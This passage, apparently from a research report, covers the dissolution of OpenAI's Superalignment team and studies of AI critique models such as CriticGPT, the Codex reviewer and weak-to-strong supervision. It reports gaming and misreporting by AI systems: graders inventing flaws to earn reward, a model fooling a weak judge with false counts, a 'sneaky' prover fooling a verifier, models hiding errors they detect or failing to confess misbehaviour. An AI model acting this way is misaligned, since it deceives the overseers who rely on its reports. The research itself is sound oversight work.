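Kahn reported in May 2024, citing about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got far less through the company's regular budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between reviews. One said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, had passed on the refusals. Neither he nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's request for comment.

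Leike and Saunders both made the general complaint under their own names. Leike wrote in May 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that crucial research was getting harder to do. Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He had worked at OpenAI for three years and was the lead author of its 2022 paper on critiques. Neither gave a figure, so the comparison with 20% and the details of the refusals depend on Kahn's unnamed sources.

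Some of those sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. Others feared losing shares they had already earned, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

If the sources were right, OpenAI treated the team worse than Leike had expected, but it is harder to show that the company broke its literal promise. If the compute was due at an even 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed a little over 4% of the July 2023 compute by the time the team ended, and some of that could have gone to other teams. No published figure shows whether the team received more or less than this. OpenAI was clearly not giving the team its share if the pledge meant 20% throughout, but if most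 of the compute was due in the fourth year, the company could have provided very little and still been on schedule.

On July 22, 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Their wording omitted the phrase "secured to date" from the original pledge. According to NDTV, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years. In an August 1 post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

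Leike said in his 2023 interview that the compute might not all go to his team, which supports OpenAI on one point. But Altman's description is much broader than the original promise. OpenAI had pledged the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had said in the same announcement that this was in addition to its work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If compute used on current models also counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target with much less work on aligning superintelligence.

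### How the team ended

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in it, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, though he remained an employee on paper until May. Kahn's sources denied reports that he had continued to lead the team remotely. Leike therefore ran the team alone for more than half of its existence, including when it published its main paper in December.

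The conflict between Sutskever and Altman began before the team was formed. Sutskever testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board fired Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Nothing in this testimony suggests that the board fired Altman over the Superalignment team.

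The crisis probably still hurt the team. Five of Kahn's sources said its compute problems grew worse afterward, and sources told him that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, since losing its most powerful advocate would have hurt a team already short of compute. In his own posts, Leike mentions only "the past few months".

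Other safety researchers left that spring. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April, saying he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leadership to handle AGI responsibly. The same month, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had credited as a contributor to the Superalignment announcement, later disputed the allegation and said he had shared a document on safety with outside researchers for feedback. By late May, Kahn counted at least six departures among safety researchers on various teams, besides Sutskever and Leike.

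Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May. On Friday, May 17, Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point (quoted in BTW Media). He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by urging the remaining employees to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024).

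The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Kahn, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other work. OpenAI could have appointed new leaders and kept the team together, so the resignations alone do not explain why the company dissolved it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than working out how to make more powerful future models safe.

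The argument for that approach is sensible, and Leike had accepted part of it. He told Filan that his team needed to know whether its work was useful, and that helping to align GPT-5 would be a good test. But he had set up the team to work on problems that models did not yet have. A company that judges safety work mainly by what it does for the next release has less reason to keep such a team. This difference in priorities fits Leike's stated reasons for leaving, though neither Altman nor Brockman gave it as the reason for dissolving the team.

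At the end of May, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the board (Fortune, 2024). Altman was one of the board members leading it, which raised concerns that the company was policing itself, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Researchers kept leaving over the summer. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman among those who had left, so all three people who wrote the 2022 alignment plan were gone.

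## Can a model's critiques help people find flaws?

In 2022, OpenAI's main evidence for assisted evaluation was an experiment, cited in its alignment plan, in which a model critiqued summaries. Saunders and colleagues reported it in detail, and OpenAI summarized the results in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). The critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed. The model also seemed able to detect some flaws that it did not describe, which is a problem for anyone relying on it to point them out.

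### The experiment

The task was to read a short story, Wikipedia article or web article and summarize what it said about a particular topic. For example, a model was asked to describe the setting of a story about the video game Minecraft. It answered that the setting was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention the game. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries, and more than 15,000 critiques.

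The researchers then fine-tuned language models to imitate the contractors, without reinforcement learning. Each model learned to write, critique and revise summaries, and to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether people would find a critique helpful. Because the same model wrote and critiqued summaries, the critic was as capable as the writer, and any information the writer had about a mistake should also have been available to the critic.

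To test the best model, the researchers asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques that the model had written and ranked by predicted helpfulness. They could adopt any of these critiques with a click.

Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On summaries written by the model, they reported at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labelers without critiques. They also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

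### Why the researchers planted flaws

These figures do not show that people judged the summaries better. A labeler who accepted every plausible complaint would also report more flaws and give lower ratings. Labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The researchers had no answer key for the summaries, so they could not tell a misleading critique of a good summary from a valid critique of a bad one.

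Some labelers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and recorded the flaw. Other labelers reviewed these summaries with or without the model's critiques. The labeler who wrote each summary then checked whether the reviewers had found the planted flaw and whether their other complaints were valid.

One misleading summary described Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs as preventing crimes by judges, although the passage gave it no authority over judges. A labeler working alone criticized the summary for two omissions but missed this error. A labeler who was shown the model's critiques caught it by adopting one of them.

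Overall, labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and probably not due to chance. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of complaints valid with assistance and 73% without it.

So labelers weren't simply accepting bad critiques, though they still accepted some. With assistance, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Labelers did not become noticeably better at rejecting bad complaints.

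A former colleague of the team reviewed the work in a forum post, also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The reviewer considered the planted flaws the paper's cleanest test and called the results a "promising sign of life", but said they did not yet show convincingly that the approach would work for alignment.

An appendix describes an earlier, less encouraging trial, in which the researchers tried to help labelers choose the better of two summaries, the kind of judgment RLHF uses. They treated the consensus of five unassisted people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made individual labelers significantly more accurate, but the effect of the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped this version because it needed much more labeling. The published experiment therefore shows that the model's critiques help people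 find more flaws, but not that they help people choose better answers.

Later studies gave more reason to worry that people would trust an assistant too much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple ways of helping people judge answers from a model they had been told was right most of the time. Neither had an overall advantage, although reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

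The kind of help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. They were more accurate when they saw search results and quoted evidence, but they relied too heavily on the AI when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A critique is also leading, so it is probably safest when it points to something the reader can check at once, as the one about judges did.

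### Using critiques to improve answers

Saunders and colleagues also had the models revise their own summaries. In one case, a summary of an article about a cricket tournament left out who won. The model's critique pointed this out, and the revised version added that Sri Lanka had won.

Larger models improved their summaries by critiquing and then revising them, while small ones made little or no progress. The method worked best when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it predicted would be most helpful. But large models also improved their summaries when the researchers asked for a better version without any critique. Writing eight of these direct revisions and keeping the best one may have worked better than using critiques.

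The forum reviewer noted that people preferred the revised summaries only about 60% of the time, which was too small an effect to settle whether the critiques were good. Refinement is weaker evidence than the planted flaws, both because the effect was small and because a model can improve a summary without identifying what was wrong with it.

### The discriminator-critique gap

The researchers measured the gap between detecting a flaw and describing it by comparing how well models could generate answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and critique answers.

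For example, one passage described Israeli soldiers taking away the father of a girl named Yafa, who had failed to find his gloves in time. Suppose a model writes two answers about what happened. Answer A correctly says that the soldiers took her father but leaves out the gloves. Answer B says that they took her mother. The researchers would choose between them in three ways:

- **Generator:** Pick an answer at random. This finds the better one half the time.
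- **Discriminator:** Ask the model how likely each answer is to have a flaw. If it puts the chance at 40% for A and 80% for B, pick A.
- **Critique:** Have the model criticize both answers, and have a person judge the critiques. Suppose it criticizes A for leaving out the gloves, which is valid but minor, and criticizes B for being badly written, which the person rejects. Only A now has a valid complaint against it, so pick B.

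The model's own estimate favored the right answer, but its critiques led the person to the wrong one.

The researchers repeated this kind of choice over many questions and measured how good the chosen answers were. One measure was how often a chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. Choosing at random scores 50%. Even a perfect method scores at most 1 − 1/(2N) when choosing among N answers, which is 75% for two answers. If the discriminator scored 62% and the critiques 58%, the discriminator-critique gap would be four percentage points.

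Models were better at detecting that something was wrong with a summary than at writing helpful critiques of it, and this gap stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models did write more helpful critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticize.

Results varied on artificial tasks where a program could check every answer and critique. In a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the model had to make every clause of a formula true, and a critique named a clause that was still false. On this task, the model's own estimate was a better guide to the right answer than the critiques. The critiques were the better guide for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading comprehension test.

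The gap can be negative because the critique method includes a checker. The model can guess that a digit is wrong, and the checker confirms or rejects the guess. The discriminator gets no such help. Critiques had the same advantage on summaries, so the positive gap there may understate the problem.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. A model might predict a flaw from a careless labeler's writing style without detecting the flaw itself. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique.

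Even a small gap could matter in training, because a model could learn to produce the flaws that its critic detects but cannot explain. Making the critic as capable as the model would not prevent this.

### What the experiment could not test

The researchers acknowledged that planting flaws gave them a known error in some summaries, but that they had no objective way to judge the rest. Labelers agreed on which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about the summaries themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) later provided collections of answers in which experts had marked the errors, so that researchers could test critics against known flaws.

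The task was also easy. People needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and the model was no better at this than they were, so the results might not hold for harder tasks.

Saunders and colleagues suggested training critics of critics for harder tasks. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested a version of this idea on Chinese exam questions in mathematics. A small model answered 46% of them correctly. People got 53% right when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they reviewed critiques instead. The gain is modest, and a model that gets most of the questions wrong is a poor substitute for one that far surpasses people.

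A more important limitation is that the models were not trained with reinforcement learning. They had learned to imitate people's critiques, so they were unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written. The model that wrote the summaries also had not learned to write them so that a critic would miss their flaws. The researchers did not know whether larger models would still become better at critiquing their own output if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI returned to critic models in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which describes CriticGPT, a model that reviewed code.

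Two problems would remain even if models became more helpful critics. Some flaws may be impossible to put into words. A person can recognize a photograph of a cat without being able to explain why it isn't a dog, and a model might likewise detect a bad plan without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Other critiques may be as hard to judge as the original answer. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of a plan to solve climate change, which raises complex economic questions that may depend on predictions about the climate.

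### Can newer models find and state their own errors?

Models sometimes miss a mistake in their own answer that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models not specially trained to reason, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it.

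Inserted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4 to 11% of them. They may not have known that the rest were wrong.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in stronger models. It used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.99 when they judged code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when they judged it in the same reply that they wrote it in, mainly because they rated incorrect code too highly. Developers can avoid some of this by asking for the critique in a new conversation.

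Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on a small model's internal activity as it solved math problems. The classifier separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. But when asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. This looks like a modern version of the discriminator-critique gap, because the model has information about its errors that it doesn't report.

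The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a classifier can score well partly by recognizing hard problems. Saunders and colleagues had avoided this by choosing between answers to the same question. When Yuan and colleagues used their classifier to choose among 12 solutions to each problem, it did little better than chance at best. With one model it was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice, and with another it was right 70% of the time, compared with 72%. Taking the most common answer was right 75% of the time with both. The classifier did give wrong solutions higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, so it could detect errors to some extent, but not well enough to be very useful for choosing a solution.

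*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also suggests that models' internal activity contains relatively little information about errors that isn't in their outputs. Adding internal activity to a detector that already used the model's outputs raised its AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06, depending on the model and task. On the task with the smallest gains, the original detector was already close to perfect.

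Training can improve a model's critiques. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and noticed that it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if it invented the flaws it reported. They added a second model to check whether the flaws were real. The critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy, although the second model provided both those scores and part of the training reward.

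The model that wrote the proofs tended to rate them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for assessing its proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it could not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

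*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method that OpenAI tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a failure does not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehavior that it failed to admit was therefore higher than 4.4%.

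Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessions work because checking one admitted failure is easier than searching an answer for every possible one. In one experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge by labeling sentences with false word counts. The same judge graded the model's confessions, which still became more accurate during training because the judge could verify a false count once the model had pointed it out.

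When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not realized it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can get models to report the errors they detect, but reviewers still need another way to find the errors that models don't recognize.

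## Do AI critics catch bugs that paid reviewers miss?

OpenAI's next major test of critique models used computer code instead of summaries. In June 2024, a month after the company broke up the Superalignment team, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews Python programs written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, whereas the 2022 critics had only imitated people's critiques. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the same code, but it also invented problems more often. The researchers did not test whether its help would produce a better-trained model.

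One task asked for a function that would open a file only if it was inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out that an attacker could get past it by giving another folder a similar name. A file in /safedir-old, for example, would pass the check. The same review also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

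### Why plant bugs?

Someone rating a critique may not know whether an obscure claim about a software library is true, and may not notice a serious bug that the critique left out. The contractors therefore started by planting bugs of their own:

1. A contractor edits a program that ChatGPT wrote so that it contains a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it during a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered program and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
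3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the program, three by models and one based on their own description. They score each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything else serious, whether it invented a problem, and how good it was overall.
4. OpenAI trains a reward model on the overall rankings and uses it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

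The planted bug gives raters a known error to check critiques against. A rater who didn't know about the bug might well prefer a critique that makes five confident complaints and misses it to one that identifies it in a single dull remark, but the contractor who planted it knows that the second is more useful. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 graded that comparison in place of people.

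However, the anchor covers only the planted bug. Raters had to decide for themselves whether the critique's other complaints were real, and they agreed less about those. The critic therefore got a better training signal for finding bugs than for not making them up.

### Thoroughness and false alarms

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an imaginary one. The researchers controlled this trade-off with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the model start a new comment by quoting part of the program, and generates four possible continuations. The reward model picks the best two, and the procedure generates four continuations of each. After three rounds of this there are 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 critiques to choose from. The procedure then selects the one with the highest value of

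reward model score + m × number of quoted passages

where m sets how much to favor longer critiques. For example, suppose a critique with two comments has a score of 1.5 and one with five comments has a score of 0.9. If m is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4. If m is 0.3, the long one wins by 2.4 to 2.1. OpenAI could therefore make the critic more or less cautious without retraining it. The standard version of CriticGPT made four comments on average.

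The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings with each setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

### What the critic found

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for training ChatGPT. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years, and they spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. They could also turn down tasks, but did so only 4% of the time.

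On programs with planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and the model caught many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they didn't know particular libraries, and finally because some bugs were very hard to spot. They also thought some people could surely outperform the model. The result is about typical paid reviewers, whose judgments OpenAI was using, rather than the best programmers.

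The researchers also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's 63% of the time in this test. These bugs were more realistic but easier to find, since an earlier contractor had already noticed each one. The test can therefore show that CriticGPT writes useful reviews, but not that it finds natural bugs that people miss.

Some evidence comes from CriticGPT's reviews of many ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%.

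The two percentages are not quite comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. It therefore reflects the critic's ability to pick out suspicious answers as well as the effect of reading its critique. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because of a problem that didn't exist. But the contractors had clearly passed many answers that they would not defend on a closer look, and the critic helped OpenAI find them.

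McAleese and colleagues also estimated that matching the critic's performance on planted bugs by scaling up ordinary ChatGPT training would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute. They called this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to the kind of bug the critic was trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to ignore types of error that contractors rarely planted.

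The experiment also cast doubt on using the discriminator-critique gap to measure whether a model reports the flaws it can detect. The researchers trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model can evidently describe flaws that a classifier built from a similar model misses, so a small gap would not prove that the critic reports every flaw it could.

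### What people added

In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's review as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented problems and petty complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than unassisted reviews.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more accurate reviews than CriticGPT did alone, but not more thorough ones. Raters preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones 60% of the time, slightly less than the 63% for CriticGPT alone, though the difference is within the margin of error. Jain and colleagues later noted that the human-AI team did not outperform the AI alone. This result is common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than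 the better of the two alone.

For RLHF, though, the team's reviews might be more useful than the raw preference rates suggest. At equal thoroughness, they contained fewer false alarms than the search procedure could achieve at any setting. Whether this matters depends on how much false alarms harm training, which nobody had measured.

### Does better criticism train a better model?

McAleese and colleagues wanted to improve the ratings that train models such as ChatGPT. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the ratings, and that better ratings would produce a better model. They acknowledged that if the critic keeps making the same mistake, it may replace people's scattered errors with a consistent one, which reinforcement learning can exploit much more easily.

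They did test the first half of the assumption in an experiment reported in an appendix. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running either. Tests had already established the right answer. Critiques did not significantly help them choose. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic got one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs in the wrong solutions. This early critic also lacked the search procedure, so CriticGPT might have done better. But the model's critiques in the 2022 trial had not clearly helped people choose between answers either.

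Later work has come closer to the missing experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a critic as a source of training rewards and lets the critic agree with an answer as well as object to it.

CriticGPT had other limits. The programs it reviewed were short, usually a few hundred tokens, and it could not search a project with many files. The researchers did not study bugs spread across several distant parts of a program. Planted bugs also differ from the ones models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs instead. OpenAI's prover-verifier work soon included a "sneaky" model that was rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled a verifier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*.

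### From CriticGPT to Codex

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was beginning to add similar models to its RLHF labeling process, but admitted that trainers sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about imaginary bugs. Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described a successor built into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. The team wrote that the earlier research had influenced its methods but was not suitable for deployment.

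The new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers normally review before merging them into a project. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to comment only when this quantity was positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. At 30%, the result is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. OpenAI accepted that the product would miss some bugs as a result, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often.

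In training, OpenAI instead uses automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible in the code its models write, and accepts more false alarms. This is a significant change from the original plan, in which CriticGPT was supposed to help a person give a rating, and the person could throw out its bad comments. An automated check affects training directly, so its errors matter more.

OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. It also reviewed every pull request within OpenAI, where authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues also reported that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but gave no figure.

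Developers outside OpenAI have often been less receptive to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The study covers many tools and counts only suggested code, so it does not contradict OpenAI's figure of 52.7%, but that figure is probably not typical of AI reviewers.

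The same underlying model now writes code and reviews it, and might learn to write bugs that it doesn't catch. OpenAI looks for this by comparing reviews of its model's code with reviews of people's code. Authors acted on 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% of comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was about equally effective on both. This is weak reassurance, because the percentages cover only comments the reviewer made, and it wouldn't comment on a bug it had learned to overlook.

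### How many bugs do newer reviewers catch?

The best recent figures come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects, found the pull request that introduced each one, and asked AI agents to review it without telling them it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half, which people discovered later.

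The five most important comments from the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, covered 71.9% of the bugs. A model released about five months earlier had found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, at about $3 per review. This is much more direct evidence than OpenAI had in 2024, because the bugs were real and actual reviewers had missed them.

Yang and colleagues calculated that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. People found 50%, and the agent found 64.2% of the rest, which adds 32.1 points. People and the agent never reviewed the code together, so the estimate assumes that people would look just as carefully after reading the agent's comments and would believe the agent whenever it was right.

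The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from one company's private code. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, and finding them more often required knowledge of the project. The agents also had more trouble with large changes. The benchmark measures only how many known bugs an agent finds, not how many false alarms it raises, so it can't measure the trade-off between the two that CriticGPT's designers struggled with.

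### Does the help mislead people?

An AI review can narrow what human reviewers look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, some from scratch and others starting from a ChatGPT review. The ChatGPT reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who saw them found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without them.

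The developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments and tended to concentrate on the lines it had mentioned. They reported more minor issues but no more of the serious ones. ChatGPT missed, for example, that a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16. The reviews took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was small, with 24 reviews in each group, and used a model that is now very old. But a better model would not necessarily remove the problem, since people who trust it more have less reason to look elsewhere.

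Tufano and colleagues recommended showing developers the AI's review only after they have finished their own. Developers would then still search independently, which Yang and colleagues' 82.1% depends on, but they would not save time.

Another option is to give people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI judged 87.7% of claims correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. But people did better on the claims where the AI was least confident. Using human judgments for just those claims raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the raters evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and a model that had learned to hide errors would probably not mark them as uncertain.

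Over-reliance has already appeared. In a November 2025 talk about the Codex reviewer, Trębacz said that people at OpenAI were starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to release. She also said that several times she had thought one of the reviewer's comments on her own code was wrong, and realized it was right only after investigating for an hour. If a programmer needs an hour to check a comment on her own code, a contractor rating someone else's code is likely to misjudge many such comments.

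*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% said their organizations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

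## Can a weak supervisor bring out what a stronger model knows?

With its main paper, published in December 2023, the Superalignment team turned from assisted evaluation to generalization. Burns and colleagues trained large language models on labels produced by much smaller ones. The large models nearly always outperformed the small ones at the task. But they usually fell well short of what they could do with correct labels, and they did especially badly at judging chatbot answers, the task that matters most for RLHF.

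### Small models in place of people

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

The researchers used base models, which OpenAI had pretrained but not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest was GPT-4 itself, and the range covered about seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, or a factor of ten million. Each experiment needed three training runs:

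1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of the training data, then have it label the other half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when it uses everything it knows.

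Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The weak supervisor might assign a correct answer only a 30% probability of being right. The student then trains to predict 30% for that answer, and nothing in its training data marks the label as a mistake.

To score the student, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

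Weak-to-strong performance is the student's score. If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the strong ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 89% and the ceiling is 90%, one percentage point of accuracy separates a PGR of 0% from 100%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a PGR of 1,537.5% in one setting, which was possible only because the gap there was tiny.

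Burns and colleagues checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they could have chosen methods that happened to suit their tests. To guard against this, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

### How much of the gap did students recover?

The first setting was 22 standard sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

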